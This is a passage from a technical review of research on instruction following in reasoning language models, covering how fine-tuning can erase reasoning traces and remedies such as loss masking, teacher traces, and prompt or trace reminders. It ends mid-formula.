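Trace length explained very little. For precision constraints, longer traces were associated with slightly more passes (a correlation of 0.18), the opposite of what the distance explanation predicts. Some failures also seem to start before the trace does. Senthil Kumar took prompts on which the model failed a precision constraint only with the trace on, and replaced some of the internal values the model computed while reading the prompt with those from the run without a trace. In 52% of these cases, at least one such replacement restored compliance. The replacement may also have changed how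 the model went on to reason, so this doesn't rule out a role for the trace.

### Instructions about the trace itself

Users sometimes want to control the reasoning trace as well as the response. They may need the trace in a language they can read, or short enough to fit a budget. The benchmark *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow such instructions, using 300 questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. Each question comes with one of six instructions for the trace: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capitals or avoid commas.

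Across six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters, an average of 15.6% of traces complied when the instruction applied to the trace, against 57.3% of responses when it applied to the response. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, complied in about 25% of its traces and 78.7% of its responses. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals. Instructions about which language to use were the exception, and DeepSeek-R1 followed them every time, perhaps because its developers had rewarded traces for staying in the intended language.

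Distance from the instruction does not easily explain why models comply much less often in the trace than in the response, since the trace starts right after the prompt and is closer to the instruction. Training offers a simpler explanation. Kwon and colleagues point out that large-scale reinforcement learning rewards the final result and gives little weight to the form of the trace.

Every model also tended to produce fewer compliant traces on harder datasets, where it answered fewer questions correctly. This remained true after adjusting for trace length, but each model's correlation is based on just five datasets, and the adjusted correlation for DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.10.

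Telling a model that its trace had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average. However, no model exceeded 45% compliance, and every retry requires generating another trace. Part of the gain came from word limits, which the models met more easily because their second traces were often shorter.

Kwon and colleagues also tried fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on its own traces after editing them to comply. Simple rules could put a trace into capitals or remove its commas, while GPT-4o handled translation and shortening. The results show a clear cost:

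| GPT-OSS-20B | Traces that comply | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11% | 77% |
| After 238 examples | 27% | 73% |
| After 953 examples | 44% | 68% |

With 300 questions, the first 4-point drop in accuracy could be noise, but the full 9-point drop is less likely to be. Kwon and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, since the training prompts differed from the test questions. Forcing a model to reason in capitals or JSON might also make its reasoning worse, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

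### Long-range recall in hybrid models

Training on long traces could also weaken compliance by making a model worse at retrieving information from far back in its context. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a loss in hybrid models. Most layers in these models use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, and only a few keep ordinary attention to every token. The compression saves computing on long inputs, but it makes recall depend heavily on the few ordinary layers.

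They tested recall by hiding a fact in a long text and asking for it. On one of the harder versions of this test, HypeNet-9B, a hybrid model with 9 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| HypeNet-9B | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.2 | 95.8 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| After mathematics with reasoning traces | 89.0 | 64.2 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| After ordinary instruction data | 86.4 | 97.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |

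Fine-tuning on reasoning traces severely reduced long-range recall, while ordinary instruction tuning improved it and raised the IFEval score from 14.0 to 27.2. The size of the loss varied between models. HypeNet-5B lost about 10 points on the recall test at 256,000 tokens and almost nothing at 32,000.

Their explanation is that each step of a written solution depends mostly on the steps just before it. If that holds strictly, they prove that the average training signal on the attention between two tokens $\tau$ positions apart is at most

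$$g(\tau) \le C' e^{-\tau/W},$$

where $C'$ and $W$ are constants. The signal fades exponentially with distance, so training keeps adjusting attention to suit nearby text and does little to maintain its long-range use. The affected weights are the query and key matrices, which determine where the model looks, rather than the value matrices, which determine what it takes from there.

This suggests a repair that needs no training, called QK-Restore. It puts the old query and key matrices back into the ordinary attention layers and keeps everything else from the fine-tuned model, so the developer must still have the weights from before fine-tuning. At 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B recovered from 9.4 to 19.6 on the test above and from 22.8 to 42.6 on another. Its MATH-500 score fell from 39.8 to 37.6.

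The MathIF results are hard to explain this way. Fu and colleagues' outputs never exceeded 16,384 tokens, and at 32,000 tokens the three HypeNet models had lost almost nothing or had improved, although another hybrid, Jet-Nemotron-2B, fell from 95.6 to 57.8. The experiments on hybrids didn't measure whether the loss of recall led to broken constraints, and they covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that their developers had converted from ordinary models. The finding matters most to people adapting hybrid models for very long documents, who can't assume the model will still follow an instruction at the top.

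### Adding reminders to the prompt or trace

Whatever the cause, several remedies leave the weights alone. Repeating the constraint at the end of the trace is among the simplest, and it had very different effects on the three models that Fu and colleagues tested:

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 (hard) | 59.29 (hard) | 70.00 | 63.81 |
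| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 (hard) | 21.66 (hard) | 31.67 | 22.38 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 32.26 (soft) | 33.14 (soft) | 51.90 | 30.00 |

The change may be worthwhile for Qwen3-32B, which gained 15 points of compliance and lost 6 points of correctness. The smaller models lost far more correct answers than they gained in compliance. By the bounds in the previous section, Qwen3-32B's joint accuracy was between 13.8% and 43.8% before the change and between 23.1% and 59.3% after it. It probably rose, but the ranges overlap, so a developer would have to count the responses that are both correct and compliant to be sure.

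Thinking Intervention puts a reminder of the user's constraints at the start of the trace, in the first person. If the user asks for an itinerary without commas, the trace opens with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas," and the model continues from there. On IFEval, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose by 5.74 points for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model, 4.99 for the 14-billion one, 6.65 for the 32-billion one and 2.96 for QwQ-32B.

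Ordinary prompting can achieve much of this. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports that, for R1-Qwen-32B, thinking intervention beat the plain prompt by 6.7 points but beat a prompt that restated the constraints by only 1.9. Combining the two reminders worked best, with 77.63% for R1-Qwen-32B and 82.44% for QwQ-32B. It is unclear whether the start is always the best place for the intervention, because the published comparison of positions used safety tests rather than IFEval. On those tests, early insertion beat later insertion.

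The extra computation is negligible, but something has to turn each request into a reminder, and the experiments used another language model for that. The developer must also be able to write into the reasoning trace. This is easy with open weights, but most providers of closed models don't allow it. The experiments showed gains on IFEval but didn't measure how the reminder affects accuracy on hard problems.

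When constraints conflict, a reminder may be less useful than advice on how to reconcile them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, add such advice to the prompt automatically. For a text that must be comprehensive but under 200 words, the advice might be to use sections with bullet points for the key details. With this advice, GPT-4o met 88.7% of IFEval's constraints, up from 78.9%, and accuracy on reasoning tests didn't fall. They report an average computing overhead of 24.5%, which seems low for a procedure that samples 11 outputs to estimate how the constraints interact. Four of their six models don't write long traces, so the benefit for reasoning models is less certain.

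### Second attempts and selective reasoning

Li and colleagues compared four remedies for the damage that step-by-step prompting does. One adds a few worked examples to the prompt. In self-reflection, the model checks its first answer against the constraints and revises it if necessary. The other two remedies skip the reasoning when it seems unlikely to help, and leave that decision either to the model or to a separate classifier. These are some of the scores on IFEval, as the percentage of constraints met under loose scoring:

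| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Worked examples | Self-reflection | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
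| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

Most of these are instruction-tuned models that reasoned only because they were prompted to. Built-in reasoning seems to do less harm. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, scored 85.2, although the two also differ in training.

Worked examples were the least reliable remedy. They lengthen every prompt, and they made the Llama models perform much worse. Li and colleagues could fit only four examples into the IFEval prompt, and they suspect that outputs taken from some models were poor examples for others.

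Self-reflection was the best remedy on IFEval for about half the models, and it also beat the plain prompt for seven of 13. It needs a second pass for every request and a model good enough to judge its own work. With self-reflection, the weakest models got worse, and so did most models on ComplexBench, a test whose instructions combine several dependent requirements.

Letting the model decide whether to reason takes one short yes-or-no query. On IFEval, the models chose to reason too often, and the scores of three Llama models didn't change. On ComplexBench, this method improved every model's score, raising Llama-3.1-70B's from 60.2 to 66.7.

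The classifier gave the most consistent gains over step-by-step prompting. For each target model, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether reasoning would raise the score. Training it requires labelled outputs from the target model with and without reasoning, and the 7-billion-parameter classifier has to run before every response. They trained it on half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half, so it may do less well on requests unlike those in the benchmarks.

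The classifier's gains also look smaller when compared with the plain prompt. On IFEval, ten of 13 models scored slightly or clearly lower with the classifier than they did without any step-by-step prompt. For simple writing tasks, never asking for reasoning would have taken less compute. A developer whose users bring hard mathematics problems with constraints attached can't do the same, because skipping the trace would probably lead to fewer correct answers.

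## Why fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data removes the reasoning trace

Developers who want a more lasting change than reminders give usually fine-tune the model, often on data without reasoning traces. Twist and colleagues trained four reasoning models on such data, in two formats. In at least one format, three of the models almost entirely stopped writing traces on the kind of question they were trained on, while answering more of those questions correctly.

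### How one token ends the trace

An answer without a trace still has to fit the model's prompt template. The developer can put an empty thinking block before the answer, so that the model learns to write the opening delimiter, the closing delimiter and then the answer. Or the developer can leave out the delimiters, so that the model learns to start with the answer.

The closing delimiter causes the damage when training examples contain an empty reasoning block. A reasoning model that has just opened a trace gives a very low probability to closing it immediately. If that probability is 0.001, the delimiter adds −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 to the training loss, while an answer token with a probability of 0.7 adds only 0.36. In a response of 100 such answer tokens, the delimiter makes up about 16% of the total loss.

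How far training moves the model depends on the gradient of the loss. The model gives each possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If $y$ is the token in the training example, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{I}(v = y),$$

where $\mathbb{I}(v = y)$ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. The gradient is −0.999 for the closing delimiter, close to the largest possible, and −0.3 for the answer token. Training therefore pushes up the delimiter's score about three times as hard. It also pushes in the same direction every time. Answer tokens vary from one example to the next, but every example has the same delimiter in the same place. The pressure fades only once the model has learned to skip its reasoning.

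Leaving the delimiters out has a similar effect. The model assigns a high probability to an opening delimiter at the start of the response, so the formula gives that delimiter a gradient of about +0.999. Each example lowers the delimiter's score, whatever the first word of the response is.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a more general version of this argument in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*. Their fine-tuning data contained many tokens that contradicted the model's confident predictions, while text the model had written itself contained few. When they excluded from the loss the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty), the decline on general tests nearly disappeared. They did not measure reasoning traces, but a delimiter that closes an empty trace is an extreme case of a token that contradicts a confident prediction.

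For some models, the probability of closing the reasoning block immediately may not be so low before fine-tuning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3 to answer directly after an empty block so that developers can switch reasoning off. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the versions with up to 14 billion parameters learned both modes, with and without reasoning, from larger Qwen3 models. Fine-tuning these models on empty blocks only has to make this existing behaviour the default.

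Very little training can make a model skip its reasoning trace. In Qwen3's template, a full trace starts with one line break after the opening delimiter and an empty trace starts with two. Each option is a single token, so the model chooses between them with one token. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on equal numbers of its own correct mathematics solutions with and without traces. Afterwards it wrote a full trace in only 53.5% of its attempts at MATH-500. They then trained it on the line-break token alone for fewer than 60 updates, and the share fell to 25.0%. They wanted to save computing on easy problems, but an ordinary instruction dataset influences the same choice regardless of difficulty.

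### Four models and two formats

Twist and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and different training histories. For example, Llama-R1-8B learned its traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1, while Nemotron-7B is a Qwen2.5 model that NVIDIA fine-tuned on reasoning data. They trained the models on 2,674 chemistry questions, each with an explanation followed by the final answer, but with nothing marked as a trace.

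They trained each model with LoRA for three passes through the data, in both formats and with two random seeds. Every 100 updates they tested it on 256 questions each from held-out chemistry, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a set of short Python tasks. The model always wrote its most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding. These are the averages after 2,000 updates, in per cent:

| Model | Training format | Chemistry, correct | Chemistry, valid trace | GSM8K, correct | GSM8K, valid trace | Code, correct | Code, valid trace |
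|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 65.6 | 93.8 |
| | Empty block (default) | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.0 |
| | No block | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 70.5 | 93.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 23.8 | 83.6 | 96.5 | 99.6 | 74.2 | 99.2 |
| | Empty block | 22.9 | 61.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 71.1 | 88.3 |
| | No block (default) | 19.9 | 59.2 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 71.7 | 97.3 |
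| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 32.4 | 57.4 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 66.8 | 91.4 |
| | Empty block | 43.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 93.2 |
| | No block (default) | 54.5 | 0.2 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 68.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | Before training | 34.0 | 73.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 89.8 |
| | Empty block | 51.4 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 66.6 | 87.7 |
| | No block (default) | 53.5 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 66.4 | 88.5 |

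Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces on chemistry after training in either format, while their accuracy rose to between 51% and 54%. Every chemistry output copied the training format, with an empty trace after training with empty blocks and no trace after training without blocks.

The traces also disappeared quickly. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B's valid rate on chemistry fell to about 10% after 400 updates and to zero by update 700 with both seeds. Each update used four examples, so the model lost most of its traces before it had seen the whole dataset once.

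### Why no format is safe for every model

On GSM8K, the template's default format was the worse choice for three of the four models, though a developer might expect it to be the safest, and for Nemotron-7B the format made almost no difference. Twist and colleagues don't establish why, but the models' earlier training suggests some explanations.

An empty reasoning block is a general way to switch off reasoning in Qwen3-8B, so fine-tuning on chemistry examples that contain one could plausibly make empty blocks more common in mathematics too. Examples without delimiters don't use that switch, and after training on them, the model skipped reasoning mostly in chemistry.

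Before any fine-tuning, Llama-R1-8B omitted the trace in 42.6% of its chemistry outputs. Fine-tuning on examples without delimiters made it omit the trace almost every time. After fine-tuning on examples with an empty block, its valid rate on chemistry rose from 57.4% to 70.9%, even though every trace in the training data was empty. These examples may have taught it to write the opening delimiter more reliably, after which it usually reasoned as before.

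Olmo-3-7B's template supplies the opening delimiter, so fine-tuning on data without delimiters teaches the model to respond in a setting that won't occur after training. It is hard to predict how this will affect its output when the trace is already open.

The type of failure hints at its cause. Empty traces suggest that the model has learned to close the trace immediately. Missing traces suggest that it has stopped opening them, so supplying the opening delimiter is worth trying. Truncated traces are harder to interpret. Most of Olmo-3-7B's truncated GSM8K outputs stopped early, perhaps because the model learned from the chemistry examples to stop after an explanation and an answer, even inside an open trace. But it stopped early even more often after training on complete traces from a teacher model, so this can't be the whole explanation. Twist and colleagues suspect an interaction with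 Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this.

Truncation can also have causes other than fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B truncated 27% of their chemistry outputs before any training, and a simple weight merge by Huang and colleagues left 6.4% of outputs without a closing delimiter.

### Trained and untrained tasks

Traces disappeared mostly on questions like those in the training data. After chemistry training, valid rates on code stayed within about 2 points of their starting values in most runs. The clear exceptions were Llama-R1-8B without blocks, which fell from 91.4% to 68.6%, and Olmo-3-7B with empty blocks, which fell from 99.2% to 88.3%.

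To check whether chemistry was a special case, Twist and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on equally large sets of mathematics or coding examples. With empty blocks, training on mathematics quickly eliminated valid traces on GSM8K and caused a collapse on chemistry, but many more valid traces remained on coding problems. Training on coding examples reduced valid traces most clearly on coding problems. The researchers ran each test with one seed.

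Chemistry training may have harmed results on GSM8K more than on code partly because of the test prompts. The chemistry and GSM8K prompts both included an instruction to box the final answer, and the code prompts didn't. That shared instruction may have made the model respond to school mathematics problems more as it did to chemistry questions.

A chemistry dataset leaves other kinds of request mostly untouched, but a general dataset for improving instruction following covers writing, mathematics, code and much else. If traces disappear mainly on the kinds of request in the training data, fine-tuning on a general dataset without traces could remove them almost everywhere. Twist and colleagues didn't test such a dataset, so this is only a reasonable guess.

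### An empty trace in a tutoring study

Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) came across an empty trace by accident in *GRADE*, a separate project on using models to judge AI tutors' replies, for instance whether a reply identifies the student's mistake. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "to some extent". They tuned Qwen3-14B with LoRA on about 2,000 labelled dialogues and then ran it with reasoning switched off or on.

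The tuned model's F1 score for identifying mistakes was 0.72 with reasoning off but 0.22 with reasoning on, compared with 0.52 for the untuned model with reasoning on. Its scores for the other three judgements fell to between 0.24 and 0.29. With reasoning on, the tuned model produced an empty trace and responded with a worked solution to the mathematics problem instead of a label.

Bhalerao and colleagues blame the combination of LoRA tuning and thinking mode, since the untuned model gave an unusable answer only 1% to 2% of the time with reasoning on. They also used a learning rate 20 times that of Twist and colleagues, which may have made the damage worse. When they added 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data, the score returned to 0.72 and every output contained a usable label. A model can write a label without reasoning first, though, so the recovery doesn't prove that the traces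 came back.

### When accuracy rises without a trace

Losing the trace arguably does no harm if the model gives better answers, as it did on the chemistry task. After training, Qwen3-8B produced no traces and was right 54% of the time. Before training, it was right in only 39.6% of the outputs that had a valid trace. Its answers also took much less compute to generate after training.

However, up to 11 of the 25 points gained may come simply from outputs that now finish. Before training, 27% of the model's chemistry outputs never finished their trace, so they gave no usable answer. If those outputs had been correct as often as the finished ones, accuracy would have been about 40% rather than 29%. The rest of the gain didn't require losing the traces either, since training on traces written by a teacher model brought Qwen3-8B to 50.8% with almost every trace intact.

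The objection is weaker for other tasks. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B lost about 16 points on GSM8K, probably mostly to truncated traces. Harder problems depend much more on having a trace at all. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, averaging over 16 attempts per problem:

| Test | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.6 | 84.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4 | 25.4 |
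| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 20.8 |

With reasoning off, the model still wrote an average of 5,646 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, so it was working through problems at length in its response. A model that has learned to give a short explanation and an answer could do worse than these figures suggest.

An instruction-following score may not show that fine-tuning has removed the trace. The Qwen3 models that Senthil Kumar tested scored slightly higher on IFEval with the trace off, so a developer could see a small gain after losing the trace and take it as a sign that the training worked.

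Still, losing traces on one task doesn't always harm the others. Nemotron-7B lost all its chemistry traces, but its accuracy on GSM8K and code fell by only about 1 or 2 points, which could be noise. The lost traces would matter little to a developer who needs only chemistry answers. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) also reports LoRA runs, trained on responses alone, that raised accuracy on the target task from 77.3% to 80.6%. Scores on GPQA (hard science questions), IFEval and MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test) stayed close to where they started. Those runs used the best settings from a search, and their accuracy scores don't show whether the traces survived.

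Accuracy can also fall while the traces remain. After training with empty blocks, Llama-R1-8B produced a valid trace in every GSM8K output, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. The traces may have become shorter or worse. Developers should therefore check accuracy and traces, including on tasks outside the training data.

### How far the results reach

The collapse doesn't depend on one particular setting. Twist and colleagues also trained at half and twice the main learning rate. The lower rate generally preserved traces for longer but taught the models less chemistry, and the higher rate destroyed traces faster. Qwen3-8B's chemistry traces collapsed at all three rates. Qwen3-14B also lost its chemistry traces quickly in both formats, though this was tested with only one seed. For Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, the main experiment's two seeds gave final valid rates within 6.6 points of each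 other. Qwen3-8B's valid rate fell by 34.0 points on a fresh sample of GSM8K questions, compared with 38.3 on the original sample.

All of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and mostly from one dataset. Larger models, or models trained on a mixture of data with and without traces, may behave differently.

Every run also used LoRA, and it remains unclear whether full fine-tuning, which changes more weights, preserves traces better or worse. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a reasoning model lost more accuracy on two coding benchmarks with a small LoRA adapter than with full fine-tuning, but that comparison didn't measure trace preservation.

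Greedy decoding probably affected the size and timing of the collapse. Suppose training has raised the probability of closing the trace immediately to 20% on some prompt. With greedy decoding, the model still writes a trace every time, as long as another token is more likely. With sampling, it skips the trace in one attempt out of five. At 60%, the model always skips the trace with greedy decoding but still reasons in two attempts out of five with sampling. Most people run reasoning models with sampling, so they might notice missing traces earlier than Twist and colleagues did, and then see a more gradual decline.

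## Fine-tuning without losing the trace, and restoring a lost one

The collapse begins with the few tokens that delimit an empty trace, so an obvious remedy is to leave them out of the training loss. Developers call this loss masking, and it needs no extra data. Twist and colleagues found that it preserved most of the traces in two of their four models but helped much less in the other two. Part of the difference may come from how a model learned to reason before fine-tuning, which Sheikh studied directly.

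### Which tokens count

A loss mask gives every token $y_t$ in a training example a weight $m_t$ of 0 or 1, so that training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

Here $y$ covers the whole example, including the request. Qwen's *ms swift*, a guide to fine-tuning Qwen3 models, contains a convenient one-line example, a question about the capital of Zhejiang with an empty trace and a short answer. These are the parts that count towards the loss in each kind of training that Twist and colleagues compared:

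| Part of the example | Standard | Masked-think | Response-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is the capital of Zhejiang?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The two thinking delimiters, with nothing between them | Yes | No | No |
| "The capital of Zhejiang is Hangzhou." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both masks remove the direct pressure to close a trace as soon as it opens. But the delimiters stay in the text, so the model still learns to answer after an empty trace. In use, it will normally write a full trace first, so what it learned may carry over only partly.

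Masking is already a standard option in some fine-tuning software. ModelScope's *Qwen3 Best Practice* recommends the `ignore_empty_think` setting for data without traces and says it also works for models like DeepSeek-R1. As an alternative, Qwen's guide suggests keeping the loss but having every training request include Qwen3's text command for switching off reasoning. The model already tends to write an empty trace after that command, so the delimiters should produce little loss, and the model should still write traces for requests without the command. This seems plausible, but Twist and colleagues tested only the masks.

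A loss mask can also depend on the model's uncertainty. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compute the loss only on tokens where the model is unsure what comes next, and freeze the weights that matter most to skills it gained from reinforcement learning. A reasoning model is usually sure that a newly opened trace will continue, so this rule would probably also leave out the closing delimiter of an empty trace. But they aimed to raise reasoning scores with less data, not to adapt a model to answers without traces.

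### Masks and teacher traces in four models

Twist and colleagues compared the two masks with a more expensive method, adding traces written by a teacher model. They gave GPT-5-mini each chemistry question with its correct response and asked for a concise summary of the reasoning. This produced a usable trace for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples, and the other 266 stayed without one. The table gives percentages averaged over two seeds after 2,000 updates. It repeats the results for an empty block without a mask because the masked runs used the same format.

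| Model | Training | Chemistry, correct | Chemistry, valid trace | GSM8K, correct | GSM8K, valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty block, no mask | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| | Masked-think | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| | Response-only | 45.1 | 83.0 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| | Teacher traces | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | Empty block, no mask | 51.4 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
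| | Masked-think | 44.3 | 75.4 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| | Response-only | 50.0 | 82.0 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| | Teacher traces | 44.7 | 97.9 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Empty block, no mask | 43.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 100.0 |
| | Masked-think | 41.8 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 100.0 |
| | Response-only | 38.9 | 53.7 | 77.5 | 99.0 |
| | Teacher traces | 55.3 | 98.2 | 68.4 | 100.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Empty block, no mask | 22.9 | 61.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
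| | Masked-think | 20.7 | 61.9 | 64.8 | 69.3 |
| | Response-only | 31.8 | 71.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| | Teacher traces | 10.9 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

The masks clearly worked for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. On chemistry, the valid reasoning rate ended between 75% and 83% instead of at zero, above the 73% both models had before training. Nearly all remaining failures were truncated traces. Qwen3-8B also kept its GSM8K accuracy, but it learned less chemistry, reaching 43% to 45% instead of 54%. Response-only training barely reduced Nemotron-7B's chemistry gains.

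For Llama-R1-8B, the masks look effective only compared with the model's default format, which has no delimiters and left almost no valid traces on chemistry. An empty block without a mask did at least as well as either mask. If the unmasked block teaches this model to open its traces more reliably, as suggested earlier, a mask removes that useful lesson along with the harmful one. Leaving the opening delimiter unmasked and masking the rest of the block might avoid this, but Twist and colleagues didn't try it.

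Neither the masks nor the teacher traces prevented the fall in Llama-R1-8B's GSM8K accuracy described earlier. The model still lost 8 to 18 points, although nearly every output had a valid trace.

Olmo-3-7B was the hardest case. Response-only training gave it the best chemistry result, but on GSM8K both masks left fewer valid traces than the same format without a mask. Training on teacher traces did far worse, with a valid rate of 22%. In the run that Twist and colleagues examined more closely, 79% of GSM8K outputs ended inside the trace, and none had reached the length limit. The teacher's traces had closing delimiters, and the same data worked well for the other three models. When Olmo-3-7B finished a trace, it was right 96% of the time, so almost all the lost accuracy came from unfinished traces.

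Much of that damage came late in training. At the checkpoint with the highest chemistry accuracy, the Olmo model trained on teacher traces still produced a valid trace in 63% of its GSM8K outputs, and the model trained on unmasked empty blocks did so in 93%. A developer who saved checkpoints and tested the traces at each one could have stopped training before the later damage.

The high valid rates after training on teacher traces also call for some caution, because the teacher wrote concise summaries. A model that imitates them may replace its long traces with short ones without lowering its valid rate. The share of Qwen3-8B's chemistry outputs that were truncated fell from 27% to under 1%, which would fit shorter traces.

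In single-seed runs, the masks also preserved traces in Qwen3-14B, and in Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics or code. But every model that clearly did better with a mask than with the same format unmasked comes from the Qwen family, including Nemotron-7B, which is derived from Qwen2.5.

Traces can also come from the model being adapted. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses two copies of one model. Only the teacher copy is given the example answer, and the student copy learns to match the teacher's predictions on outputs that the student generated. The teacher reasons in the model's usual style, so the student gets a training signal for long traces even when the dataset contains only answers. The paper reports that this method successfully adapted Olmo-3-7B-Think to a medical task, although traces from a separate teacher model had badly damaged the same model. The method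 takes more compute than a mask because the model has to generate long outputs throughout training.

### Repeated solutions make reasoning fragile

Twist and colleagues started from finished models with very different training histories, while Sheikh controlled the training history. Popular recipes such as s1 and LIMO teach reasoning by training on a thousand worked solutions or fewer, for 5 and 15 epochs respectively. Sheikh asked whether this repetition makes the reasoning easier to damage later.

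All the main models started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base and received 140 updates of 32 examples each, with LoRA. The examples were the base model's own correct solutions to competition problems, so they taught it no new mathematics. Only the selection differed:

- The repeated-text model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
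- The fresh-solution model visited the same 579 problems as often as the repeated-text model, but saw a new correct solution at each visit.

Sheikh then trained each model on something unrelated. The most realistic stage was one epoch of 8,544 human-written instructions at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the rate of the reasoning training. Two stress tests used only 20 updates, but at three times that rate. One consisted of 640 of the same instructions, and the other of short program-writing puzzles with bare answers as targets. The table gives forced accuracy on the 221 MATH-500 problems, in per cent:

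| Reasoning training | Before the later stage | One epoch of instructions | Stress test, instructions | Stress test, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Repeated texts | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Repeated traces from gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | – | 33.7 | 1.1 |
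| Fresh traces from gpt-oss-120b | 96.0 | – | 95.4 | 95.4 |

The models' accuracy scores were indistinguishable before the later stage. Afterwards, only the models trained on repeated texts had lost much accuracy. The model trained on fresh solutions to equally few problems was unharmed, so the damage comes from repeating texts rather than from having too few problems.

The number of passes matters, but no number is safe for every model. After about three passes, the 9-billion-parameter model lost at most about 2 points in either stress test. After the same number of passes, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model fell from 96% to 80% in the bare-answer test.

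The learning rate of the later stage mattered more than its length. Sixty updates at $10^{-4}$ and twenty at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ have the same product of rate and updates, but the repeated-text model lost 13 points more than the once-trained one at the lower rate and 36 points more at the higher rate. Continuing to sixty updates at the higher rate raised this difference to 55 points. At the lower rate it stayed at roughly 10 to 13 points, whether Sheikh ran twenty updates or a full epoch.

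The range of 13 to 61 points mentioned earlier comes from the instruction stress test, where the extra loss averaged 40 points across four sets of repeated solutions. At the lower rate, the extra loss varied much less, from 13 to 18 points across three runs. The set with the smallest loss in the instruction test lost 89 points in the bare-answer test, so a model that survives one kind of later training may not survive another. The direction was the same in every mathematics run, including those on the 35-billion-parameter model and on Nemotron 3 Nano.

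A developer would like to spot a fragile model in advance. Sheikh measured how much less likely the base model's own solutions become after the reasoning training:

$$B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{q(s_i \mid s_{<i})}{p_\theta(s_i \mid s_{<i})},$$

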